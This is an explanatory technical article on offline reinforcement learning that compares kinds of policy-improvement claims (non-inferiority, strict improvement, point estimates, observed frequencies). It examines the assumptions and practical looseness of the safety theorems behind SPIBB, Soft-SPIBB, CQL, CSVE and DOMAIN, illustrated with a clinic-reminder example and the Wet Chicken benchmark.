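# Certified and Empirical Policy Improvement in Offline Reinforcement Learning

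## What it means to say that a learned policy is better

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a record of past decisions and their outcomes to learn a rule for making future decisions. Ordinary ("online") reinforcement learning lets the algorithm try actions and observe the results, usually in a simulator, where a bad action does no harm. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that accurate simulators of patients, students or customers are hard to build, so an online learner would have to make its early mistakes on real people. Offline methods learn instead from the logs that a hospital or a website already keeps, but this means that nobody has seen the new rule at work when it is time to adopt it. The claim that it is better has to be supported by a proof, a statistical test or an experiment, and each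 of these supports a different kind of claim.

*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) mentions getting more patients to turn up for a vaccination as a use of policy learning. Suppose a clinic decides whether to text a patient two weeks before the appointment, and again one week before. The *state* is what the clinic knows at the time of each decision, such as the patient's age and whether they answered the last message. The *action* is texting or not texting. The *reward* is 1 if the patient comes and 0 if not. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* runs from the first decision about a patient to that patient's appointment.

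The *expected return* J(π) is the average total reward per episode that π would earn if the clinic used it. In general

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E averages over episodes run under π, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The clinic has no reason to discount over two weeks, so its J(π) is simply the attendance rate.

The learner gets a fixed dataset D of states, actions and rewards and cannot collect more. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how the learned policy may then choose actthat rarely appear in D, so that its estimated value rests on extrapolation. The error spreads when the algorithm computes its estimates for earlier steps from its estimates for later ones. For example, if the clinic texted only three patients over eighty and all three came, texting patients over eighty will appear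 to work very well.

### Better than which policy?

The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the data, and the *baseline* is the policy that the new one has to match or beat. They are often the same. For example, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, state their guarantee relative to the behaviour policy. But they differ if the clinic decided whom to text by coin toss last spring, as a trial, and has since gone back to texting everybody. The behaviour policy is then the coin toss, and the baseline is "text everybody". Beating the coin toss is not enough reason for the clinic to adopt a new policy, because that policy could still be worse than texting everybody.

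*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which a learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy but much worse than the baseline. There are five cells in a row, and every episode starts in the middle one. Reaching the left end gives a reward of 0.1, and reaching the right end gives 1.0. The behaviour policy, which produced the data, always walks left, while the baseline always walks right. A typical offline method learns to walk left, since that is the best policy the data cover. It therefore collects a tenth of the baseline's reward.

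Other baselines are possible. Bastani and colleagues call a policy "improving" only if it beats both treating everyone and treating no one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user set the baseline as a number, and its experiments use an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Its data may come from several behaviour policies, as long as each episode is labelled with the policy that produced it.

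### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating J(π) from data that another policy produced. The oldest method is importance weighting, which counts each recorded episode more or less heavily according to how likely the new policy would be to take the same actions.

Suppose the clinic's old policy tossed a fair coin in both weeks, so that it gave every recorded action probability 0.5. One patient got a text in the first week and none in the second. The new policy would have taken those two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. The ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the weight of the episode is their product, 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72. If this patient came to the appointment, the estimate counts 0.72 of an attendance. For n episodes with weights wᵢ and returns Gᵢ, the estimate is

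Ĵ(π) = (1/n) × (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ).

Listing all the cases makes it easiest to see why this works. Suppose the new policy texts each patient with probability 0.9 in the first week and 0.8 in the second. Under the coin toss, each of the four possible sequences makes up a quarter of the records.

| Actions | Weight | Share of records × weight | Probability under the new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
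| text, none | 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| text, text | 1.8 × 1.6 = 2.88 | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| none, none | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| none, text | 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

After weighting, the records have the mix of sequences that the new policy would have produced. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many datasets equals J(π). This requires *coverage*, which means the old policy gave some probability to every action the new one might take. Thomas and colleagues note that where coverage fails, the estimate is too low on average.

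An unbiased estimate can still have a large error. If the ratio at each step can be as large as C, the weight after H steps can be as large as C to the power H, and Jiang and Xie's bound on the error grows with the square root of that maximum. If a coin toss decided whether to text in the logged data, a policy that always texts has C = 2. The largest weight is then 4 over two steps and 1,048,576 over twenty, where only about one record in a million matches the policy at every step. They call this the curse of horizon and reasonably find it unsatisfactory, because importance weighting still fails with one state and two actions, where a moderate amount of data is clearly enough to evaluate the policy.

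Another month's data would have given a different estimate, so a cautious user wants a *lower confidence bound* as well as the average. This deliberately pessimistic estimate is the average minus a margin. The margin is larger when the weighted returns vary widely, when there are few episodes, or when the user tolerates only a small failure probability δ. It is large enough that, over many fresh datasets, the bound exceeds the true value in at most a fraction δ of them.

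Thomas and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the margin on artificial data with the kind of long upper tail that importance weights produce. They ran 100,000 trials at sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, with an allowed error rate of 5%. A concentration inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, produced no errors. Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, had an error rate below 5% on small samples that approached 5% as the samples grew. A bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how the average varies, stayed near 5% throughout. A method that never errs can set its bound so far below the true value that it fails to show that good policies are better.

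### Four claims

Write π₀ for the baseline and π̂ for the policy that an algorithm returns when it receives the dataset D. The weakest of the formal promises is the *non-inferiority guarantee*:

Pr[ J(π̂) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over datasets D, and the learned policy π̂ varies with D while the clinic's patients and the baseline stay fixed. (If the algorithm also uses random numbers, one can count them as part of D.) With a baseline attendance of 60%, a slack ζ of 3 percentage points and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible datasets lead to a policy with at least 57% attendance, but the formula does not require the policy to exceed the baseline's 60%.

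Papers often describe the guarantee in stronger terms than the formula supports. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) write in the abstract of *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, the new policy "outperforms" the baseline. However, their definition includes the slack, and they state that improvement need not occur. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove J(π̂) ≥ J(π₀), without slack, but they also call this improvement even though the inequality allows the two policies to perform equally well.

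A *guarantee of strict improvement* asks for more:

Pr[ π̂ = π₀ or J(π̂) > J(π₀) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is again over datasets. The algorithm must be allowed to keep π₀, because no policy can beat a baseline that is already optimal. Bastani and colleagues include the same option in their definition of a valid algorithm, which with probability at least 1 − δ either abstains or gives a correct answer. They include it because an algorithm can find a better policy by luck, from very few records, with no sign that it has done so.

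In practice the guarantee comes from a lower bound on the gain. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) compute a lower confidence bound on J(π̂) − J(π₀) from held-out data and return π̂ only if the bound is above zero. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022), which treats one-step decision problems, computes its bound from all the data and calls it the guaranteed improvement, certifying the policy if the value is positive.

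Many papers report only a *point estimate of improvement*:

Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π₀) > 0.

The estimates in this formula may come from importance weighting or, where a simulator exists, from averaging over fresh episodes. Their difference would change with a different set of episodes, a different dataset or a different seed (the random numbers that start off the training), but the formula includes no probability and doesn't show how large that change could be. Suppose the clinic could run the new policy on 200 patients and saw 63% attend, against a known 60% for the baseline. The standard error of that 63% is about 3.4 points, which is larger than the gain. Importance weights would usually make the standard error larger.

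The last of the four is an *observed frequency of improvement*. Someone repeats the whole procedure K times in a simulation, where the true J is available, and counts:

(number of runs k with J(π̂ₖ) > J(π₀)) / K.

This frequency estimates different things depending on what changed between the runs. If each run drew a fresh dataset, it estimates the probability that the method finds an improvement in that one simulated environment, whereas a guarantee covers every environment that meets its assumptions. If only the seed changed, it estimates how often training on that one dataset produces an improvement, which could be 100% for one dataset and 0% for another. If only the test episodes changed, there was just one policy, and the share of episodes that went well describes how its returns vary. The last two frequencies can't be used to test a statement about δ.

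### What the 95% belongs to

Suppose the clinic now holds one particular policy labeled "safe with 95% confidence". The label means that the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning an unsafe policy, across the datasets it might receive. It doesn't give the chance that this particular policy is safe, because the policy has a definite attendance rate, known or not, that either meets the safety threshold or doesn't. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) argues in this same setting that the probability that a given solution is safe is either 0 or 1, so a useful constraint has to apply to the algorithm.

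This confusion is an old one in statistics, and Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list it among 25 common misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They explain that the 95% refers to how often such intervals would contain the truth over very many studies, and only if all the assumptions behind them hold. Thomas and colleagues treat calling a policy safe as a statement about our belief given the data. That seems right, but the bound alone does not determine how strong the belief should be. As Greenland and colleagues explain, a probability for a single case requires a prior distribution, an assumption about which effects were plausible before the data came in. A clinic that has seen twenty reminder schemes fail may reasonably put the chance that the twenty-first does not work at well over 5%, even after it passes the test.

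A guarantee of improvement depends on its assumptions as much as on its calculations. Thomas and colleagues assume that the future will resemble the past, and they say that their guarantees are only approximate when it does not. This would apply, for example, to a clinic whose data were collected before a vaccine scare.

### An algorithm that never fails and never helps

An algorithm that ignores D and always returns π₀ meets every non-inferiority guarantee, for any slack ζ ≥ 0 and any δ, without ever improving on π₀. Its output satisfies J(π̂) = J(π₀) for every dataset, so J(π̂) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ holds with probability 1. The algorithm also meets the guarantee of strict improvement, because it abstains every time.

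Researchers know about the lazy algorithm. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention it but set it aside because it cannot learn. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* relies on the objective function to give it a low score. Bastani and colleagues also require an algorithm to give an answer with probability at least 1 − δ. Together with validity, this means that the algorithm must return a truly better policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which rules out the lazy algorithm.

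Even a serious method can return a policy that is close to the baseline. Baseline bootstrapping, for instance, copies the baseline wherever the data are sparse, which may be almost everywhere when the dataset is small. The guarantee looks the same whether the method changed the policy a great deal or not at all, so evidence of improvement has to come from elsewhere, such as a test's power, the probability that it accepts a candidate that is truly better.

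### A thousand datasets

Repeated simulations supply two figures that a guarantee leaves out. The *harm rate* is the share of runs in which the returned policy is truly worse than the baseline, and the *improvement rate* is the share in which it is truly better. Sawarni and colleagues report both, calling the harm rate a "mistake rate", from 100 repetitions of each setting in their main experiments. Suppose someone runs a method on 1,000 simulated datasets from the clinic, with these results:

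| Returned policy | Datasets | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse than the baseline | 20 | 2% (harm rate) |
| Better than the baseline | 300 | 30% (improvement rate) |
| The baseline itself | 680 | 68% |
| Not worse (better, or the baseline itself) | 980 | 98% |

The 98% figure is the most likely to appear in an abstract, but it is the least informative, because 680 of those 980 datasets led to no change. An algorithm that always returns the baseline would have scored 100%.

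Few clinics would prefer a rival with an improvement rate of 55% to this method, with its rate of 30%, if the rival never keeps the baseline and does worse than it on the other 45% of datasets. The improvement rate also doesn't measure how often the method is right when it changes the policy, which was 300 times out of 320, or about 94%.

The harm rate also depends on which policies are counted. Across all 1,000 datasets it is 2%, which is below the permitted 5%. But 20 of the 320 policies that differed from the baseline were worse, which is 6.25%. This higher rate is the relevant one for a clinic that has just received a new policy, and the 5% guarantee doesn't cover it because it applies to all 1,000 datasets. The harm rate also counts small losses that the guarantee allows. A method that lost half a percentage point on every dataset would have a harm rate of 100% and still satisfy a guarantee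 with a slack of ζ = 3 points.

Counting runs also ignores the size of the changes. If each of the 300 improvements raised attendance by 1 point and each of the 20 failures lowered it by 20 points, the gains would total 300 points and the losses 400, so the method would lower attendance on average.

A run that counts as an improvement can still leave many people worse off, because J averages over patients. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses "harm rate" for a different quantity, the probability that a new individual gets a worse outcome under the learned policy than with no treatment. This probability is taken over both the data and the new person. In the paper's example, a treatment benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. If the treatment were the clinic's text message, attendance would rise from 40%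 to 60%, but every patient who would have come without a text would now stay at home.

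## Guarantees proved in advance

Some algorithms come with a non-inferiority guarantee that their designers can prove before anyone collects data, and the user doesn't have to set records aside for a test. The best-known is SPIBB, which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). Its guarantee requires that the sets of states and actions be finite and that the baseline be the behaviour policy, with known probabilities.

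### Copying the baseline where data are thin

SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair, such as "patient over eighty, text", occurs in the data. It also builds an estimated model of the environment, in which each pair leads to each next state as often as it did in the data and earns the average recorded reward. If a pair's count is at or below a threshold, N∧, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does. Within that constraint, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return on the estimated model. It computes the value of every action under the current policy, moves all the remaining probability in each state to the highest-valued action whose count is above N∧, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

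Suppose the clinic could also phone its patients, and has 1,000 records of patients over eighty. With N∧ = 100, the last round might look like this:

| Action | Visits | Baseline probability | Estimated attendance | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 640 | 0.64 | 60% | 0 |
| Nothing | 320 | 0.32 | 66% | 0.96 |
| Phone | 40 | 0.04 | 90% | 0.04 |

A policy learned in the ordinary way from the same model would phone every such patient on the evidence of 40 calls. The SPIBB policy still phones 4% of them and moves the other 96% to the better of the two actions with enough data. At N∧ = 500 the policy could not change in this state, because only texting would be above the threshold and its probability of 0.64 could not be moved to any other action.

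Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser variant that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. It did even better than SPIBB in most of their simulations, but the safety theorem doesn't cover it.

For SPIBB proper, the theorem is a non-inferiority guarantee with failure probability δ and slack

ζ = (4Vmax / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N∧) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π₀) ].

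Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, Vmax is a known limit on the size of the return, and Ĵ is the expected return on the estimated model. The first term is an allowance for errors in that model. The square brackets contain the model's predicted gain, which is never negative because the algorithm can choose the baseline itself. If the predicted gain is larger than the allowance, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a strict improvement. The user can compute every part of ζ for the returned policy, so ζ is a *certificate*, a numerical bound with a stated failure probability.

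The 2^|S| appears because, for each state-action pair, the proof must bound the model's error in the probability of every set of next states. There are 2^|S| such sets, and the logarithm of 2^|S| grows in proportion to the number of states.

An identity that Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, use in a related proof makes it easier to see why copying helps. For any policy π,

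J(π) − J(π₀) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q₀(s,a) × [ π(a|s) − π₀(a|s) ],

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under π, and Q₀(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the baseline afterwards. Wherever π copies the baseline, the square bracket is zero, so the value of that pair drops out of the sum, however badly the data estimate it. Only the pairs that π changes remain, and SPIBB changes a pair only when it has more than N∧ records of it. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is where that factor in ζ comes from.

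The new policy should rarely reach parts of the environment with few records, because it can only get there by copying the baseline or by taking well-recorded actions. If a well-recorded action often led to some state, that state would also appear often in the data. Any action that is still rare in that state is one the baseline seldom takes, and the new policy takes it just as seldom.

In 2016, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow had tried a more direct approach, robust baseline regret. They looked for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across all environments compatible with the data. This is close to what a cautious user would want, but they proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Their approximation assumed that the model has no error in the baseline's own transitions, and Laroche and colleagues report that the safety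 test it relies on failed every time in their experiments. The same paper also has a theorem for ordinary learning on the estimated model, which requires enough visits to every state-action pair. In practice, some pairs have almost no visits, which makes the bound trivial. SPIBB uses the same style of proof but applies the requirement only to the pairs it changes.

Laroche and colleagues call their bounds Bayesian because the bounds start from a probability distribution over environments given the data. But the square root in ζ comes from a concentration inequality, which holds the environment fixed and treats the dataset as random, so δ can be read in the usual way, as a limit on the probability of drawing a dataset for which the bound fails.

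### Two million visits per pair

Scholl and colleagues checked what the theorem requires in a small problem called Wet Chicken. A boat floats on a river that ends in a waterfall. The river is a grid of 5 × 5 cells, each of which is a state. The reward rises from 0 to 4 as the boat gets closer to the edge, and a boat that goes over starts again at the far end. There are five actions: drift, hold, paddle back, left and right. The baseline steers for the middle of the river and picks an action at random 10% of the time. Its expected return is 29.8, compared with 43.1 for the best policy and 20.7 for a policy that always acts at random.

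To find the threshold before seeing any data, one has to leave out the predicted gain and solve for N∧:

N∧ = ( 32 V²max / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ).

With Vmax = 20 (after shifting the returns to centre on zero), γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a slack of 8, the first factor is 80,000 and the logarithm is 25.85, so the formula requires about 2.07 million visits per pair. Scholl and colleagues report 1,832,114, which is the formula's result for δ = 0.95, but this error doesn't change their conclusion that the requirement is impractically large for such a small problem.

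The number of records needed is larger still, because SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two of the state's actions are above the threshold. This baseline takes each of its four less favoured actions 2% of the time, so a second action would pass 2.07 million visits only after the boat had been in that state about 103 million times.

A slack of 8 also allows the expected return to fall from 29.8 to 21.8, which is hardly better than acting at random. Because ζ is squared in the formula, a slack of 1 would require 64 times as many visits, or about 132 million per pair. Guaranteeing any improvement would require about 750,000 visits per pair, even if the model predicted the largest gain possible in this problem, 13.3.

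Nobody runs SPIBB with such thresholds. When Scholl and colleagues tuned it for performance on Wet Chicken, they chose N∧ = 7. At that value, the theorem's allowance is about 4,350 in a problem where all returns lie between 0 and 80, so the theorem is true but rules out nothing. When SPIBB does well in simulations with a tuned threshold, it does so because copying the baseline works as a rule of thumb, and the proof provides no numerical assurance.

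SPIBB's theorem scales better with the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), than importance weighting, whose weights grow exponentially with the horizon (the "curse of horizon"). For a fixed Vmax, the theorem's slack grows in proportion to the horizon. If Vmax also grows with the horizon, as it does when rewards keep arriving, the slack grows with the square of the horizon, and the number of visits needed to keep the slack constant grows with the fourth power. Unlike importance-weighting bounds, however, SPIBB's bound depends on the number of states.

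### The Soft-SPIBB proof and its repair

A threshold is a blunt tool, since it treats a pair with seven visits as unknown and a pair with eight as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes proposed a softer rule in 2019, called Soft-SPIBB. It gives each state a budget ε for departing from the baseline, and changes to poorly recorded actions use up more of it:

Σₐ e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε.

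The uncertainty e(s,a) shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. The method outperformed SPIBB in simulations, and its designers presented it as provably safe.

Their proof assumed a limit on how quickly uncertainty grows. When the baseline is followed for one step from any state-action pair, the average uncertainty of the possible next pairs must be at most κ times that of the starting pair, for some constant κ below 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, this means that average uncertainty may grow by at most about 5% per step.

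Scholl and colleagues found a very simple counterexample to the assumption. One starting state has a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Suppose n = 4 and the data contain 100 episodes, 25 for each end state. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so it doubles in one step, from a multiple of 1/10 at the start to the same multiple of 1/5 at each end state. In general, average uncertainty grows by a factor of at least √n, and it grows more if the episodes are split unevenly. For any γ above about 0.71, two end states are enough to break the assumption.

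Real problems often have this structure, because data become sparse wherever paths branch. Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on the randomly generated environments used in the Soft-SPIBB experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied it at every state-action pair. The counterexample removes the reason for believing that Soft-SPIBB can't return bad policies, though it doesn't show that it does. Scholl and colleagues note that later work had already repeated the safety claim.

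Their repair, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, adds a second constraint. In every state the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline according to Q̂(s,a), the average return that followed action a in state s in the records:

Σₐ Q̂(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σₐ Q̂(s,a) π₀(a|s).

The proof then follows from the identity for J(π) − J(π₀). Split the true value Q₀ into the estimate Q̂ and an error. The part with Q̂ can't be negative, because of the new constraint. The budget limits the part with the error to εGmax per state, where Gmax is the largest possible return in absolute value, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

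J(π̂) ≥ J(π₀) − εGmax / (1 − γ).

In Wet Chicken, Gmax is 40, and ε = 0.01 gives a slack of 8. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may move all the probability from one action to another once each has about 680,000 visits. With 10,000 visits each, it may move about 12 percentage points, whereas SPIBB, with its threshold set for the same slack, could move none. But this slack has no term for predicted gain, so it is never negative, and the theorem can't guarantee a strict improvement.

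The theorem also requires the returns used to compute each Q̂(s,a) to be independent. Scholl and colleagues tested their bounds on long unbroken trajectories, where the returns from two nearby visits share most of their rewards. Such returns can be only approximately independent, and only if the visits used are far apart.

In that test, with a slightly more random baseline that scored 29.5 and a million recorded steps, the guaranteed level was 21.5, while the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1. A sharper inequality, which accounts for how much the recorded returns vary, raised the average of the worst 1% to 35.4 but did not change the guarantee. A different method, DUIPI, gave a bound of 37.6, much closer to its measured result of 38.0. But it assumes that the values follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between them, so the reliability of its bound depends on how accurate those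 approximations are.

### Tighter bounds and what they save

The 2^|S| in SPIBB's theorem allows for the possibility that every action could lead to every state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed it with a change to the proof alone. They replace an action that has many possible next states by a chain of yes-or-no questions: does it lead to the first state or not, and if not, does it lead to the second, and so on. Each question has two possible outcomes, so it has only four sets of outcomes instead of 2^|S|. The chain adds extra states, up to |S|²|A| in all, but they enter only through a logarithm:

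N∧ = ( 32 V²max / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) × ln( 8|S|²|A|² / δ ).

The user runs the same algorithm, without building the chain, and gets a smaller ζ. The number of required visits now grows logarithmically rather than linearly with the number of states. For Wet Chicken, it falls by 43%, to about 1.18 million. For a problem with 100 states and four actions, the two formulas differ by a factor of about five, although Wienhöft and colleagues give a factor of ten.

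They tighten the bound again by computing the exact interval for a yes-or-no probability from the beta distribution, which lowers the Wet Chicken figure to about 870,000. This also changes what the confidence means, though they don't dwell on it. The interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all values of the unknown probability as equally plausible before any data is seen. The confidence is therefore about environments given the data and depends on that prior, whereas the earlier bounds hold for any fixed environment.

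The requirements for the same problem, with a slack of 8 and δ = 0.05, compare as follows:

| Bound | Visits per pair | Where they are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petrik and colleagues, 2016 | 517,000 | At all 125 pairs |
| Laroche and colleagues | 2,068,000 | Only where the policy changes |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, two outcomes | 1,179,000 | Only where the policy changes |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, beta interval | About 870,000 | Only where the policy changes |
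| Scholl and colleagues, repaired soft rule | About 680,000 | For a complete switch between two actions |

These savings are in the proofs. Wienhöft and colleagues also measured a saving in use, but only indirectly, because they regard even the improved thresholds as infeasible. They picked an ordinary tuned threshold for SPIBB, computed the slack that the old theorem gives for it, and then reran the algorithm with the smaller threshold for which the new theorem gives the same slack. In their experiment on a 25-state grid world, the version with the beta interval began to beat the baseline with about half as much data.

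Engelen and colleagues use knowledge about the environment so that they need less data. On a slippery floor, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. If the user knows that several pairs share the same transition probabilities, the algorithm can add their counts together before comparing them with N∧. Twenty such pairs with 100 visits each then count as having 2,000. The guarantee still holds if the user is right about what is shared, because the combined records are then repeated draws from one distribution. They also remove, without using any data, actions that can't be optimal, such as one whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst.

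Pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in a grid world and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, and removing actions cut it by about as much in other environments. The proof establishes that these steps are valid, but the size of the reduction was measured only in experiments and depends on how much structure the environment has. Most of the experiments used N∧ = 200. In one of these, a simulated taxi, the theorem's bound on the loss is about 2,895, far larger than any loss that occurred.

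Pooling can also increase the harm from an unlucky dataset, since one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In Engelen and colleagues' experiments, pooling lost more than plain SPIBB on the unluckiest datasets, so their results don't support their claim that it is guaranteed to perform at least as well.

A different kind of extension deals with baselines that nobody has written down. A clinic whose receptionists decide whom to phone has records of their decisions but not the probabilities behind them. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate each probability by its recorded frequency and run SPIBB with the estimate. The guarantee against the true baseline still holds, but the failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, and the slack becomes

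ζ + ( 2Rmax / (1 − γ) ) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2n ),

where Rmax is the largest reward in absolute value and n is the number of trajectories. This costs data and does not save any. In a problem of Wet Chicken's size with δ′ = 0.01, keeping the extra slack down to 1 would take about 1.26 million separate trajectories. A single recording counts as one trajectory however long it runs.

No choice of N∧ removes the extra term. Simão and colleagues explain that otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy, which would be absurd. Their proof is less rigorous than the others in one place, where it treats the estimated baseline as independent of the data it came from and justifies this with a verbal argument that the dependence can only help. In their simulations, using the estimated baseline reduced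 performance slightly in small finite problems and more in a continuous one.

### From counts to neural networks

All these theorems rely on counting. A robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds, and no two records contain exactly the same one, so almost every count is zero or one. Laroche and colleagues built a neural-network version of SPIBB that replaces counts with pseudo-counts, which also include similar states, weighted by a distance that the user chooses. The theorem does not cover pseudo-counts. Simão and colleagues name the lack of a good measure of uncertainty as the main limitation of these methods.

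Most deep offline methods take another approach. They leave the policy free to choose but lower the estimated value of choices that the data don't support. The standard example is conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A Q-function estimates the return that follows each action in each state. Ordinary training adjusts it until its estimate for one step agrees with the recorded reward plus its estimate for the next. CQL adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

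α × ( average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ).

The penalty lowers the estimated values of actions that the learned policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. If α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is below its true value with high probability, so the network's extrapolation errors are unlikely to make the policy appear better than it is.

Kumar and colleagues go on to prove that the result is a "ζ-safe" improvement on the behaviour policy. Several later papers contain a theorem of the same form. The one by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, whose method is called CSVE, shows most clearly what goes into ζ. CSVE applies the penalty to unfamiliar states where CQL applies it to unfamiliar actions. Its theorem has J(π̂) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ,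 where

ζ = 2 × ( C_r / (1 − γ) + γRmaxC_T / (1 − γ)² ) × E[ √( |A| / |D(s)| ) × √( E[ π̂(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ] ) ] − [ Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π₀) ].

Like SPIBB's formula, this one subtracts the gain that the estimated model predicts from an allowance for errors in that model. |D(s)| is the number of records of state s. The last square root measures how far the new policy departs from the old one, and the outer average is over the states that the new policy visits in the estimated model. The constants C_r and C_T limit how much the recorded average rewards and transition frequencies, respectively, can differ from their true values.

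We can't compute ζ for a trained network and attach it to the policy as a certificate, because several of the quantities in it have no usable value. Chen and colleagues assume that the constants exist and don't derive them. In a finite problem, one can derive C_T from the same concentration inequality that SPIBB uses, and for Wet Chicken it is about 7.2. But that calculation contains 2^|S|, so it gives no finite answer when the states are continuous. The factor |A| is also infinite in the continuous-control tasks on which Chen and colleagues test their method. Where a state has no records, they replace the infinite term 1/√|D(s)| with a number that is "large yet finite".

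Even under favorable assumptions, the result is too loose to be useful as a numerical bound. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1, C_T = 1, a single action and one record per state, the allowance is at least 19,800, although no return can exceed 100. Reducing the allowance to 1 would require about 390 million records of each state.

The theorem also describes the exact best policy for a penalised model, with a separate value stored for every state, rather than the network that training produces. The practical algorithm approximates the values with neural networks, improves the policy by gradient steps, and adjusts α as it goes. The theorem requires α to be "sufficiently large", and the threshold depends on the same unknown constants. Kumar and colleagues extend one of their lower bounds to linear models and to an idealised description of neural networks. But their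 main analysis assumes, for simplicity, that every action occurs at least once in every recorded state, which is impossible for a dataset with continuous actions.

A smaller gap is that the theorem, as Chen and colleagues state it, uses the behaviour policy estimated from the data as its baseline. Simão and colleagues showed that moving from an estimated baseline to the true one requires extra slack.

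The theorems are still useful because they show that the penalty helps in a simplified setting, and that the result improves with more records, a shorter horizon and a smaller departure from the old policy. This is a good reason to try a method, but the evidence that it performs well comes from benchmark scores.

### When ζ means the opposite

*DOMAIN* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) also proves a "ζ-safe policy improvement". Its method trains a model of the environment, generates artificial data with it, and penalises the artificial data most where the model seems least accurate. Readers comparing this theorem with the others need to check the sign of ζ, because the inequality here is J(π̂) − J(π₀) ≥ ζ, so a larger ζ means a stronger guarantee.

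| | CSVE | DOMAIN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality | J(π̂) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ | J(π̂) ≥ J(π₀) + ζ |
| Meaning of ζ = 5 | A loss of up to 5 is allowed | A gain of at least 5 is guaranteed |
| Strict improvement follows if | ζ < 0 | ζ > 0 |

Both theorems guarantee real improvement only if the predicted advantage is larger than the allowance for error, and neither proves that it is. In DOMAIN the allowance has two parts, one for the limited number of records and one for the difference between the learned model and the true environment. The second can't be computed offline because the user doesn't know the true environment. Liu and colleagues could measure their model's errors because their test environments are simulators.

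They do argue that ζ will be positive. The advantage term in their formula is λ/(1 − γ) times the new policy's average penalty minus the old policy's, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The old policy stays close to the data, so its penalty should be small and the difference should be positive. They conclude that a large enough λ ensures ζ > 0.

I'm not able to follow that last step.

The new policy itself depends on λ, and raising λ moves the policy away from the penalised choices, so the difference shrinks as λ grows. In the corresponding step of the proof by Chen and colleagues, the penalty term can never exceed the gain that the estimated model predicts, and the range of possible returns caps that gain. A stronger penalty therefore can't make the guaranteed improvement arbitrarily large.

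### Pessimism about the difference

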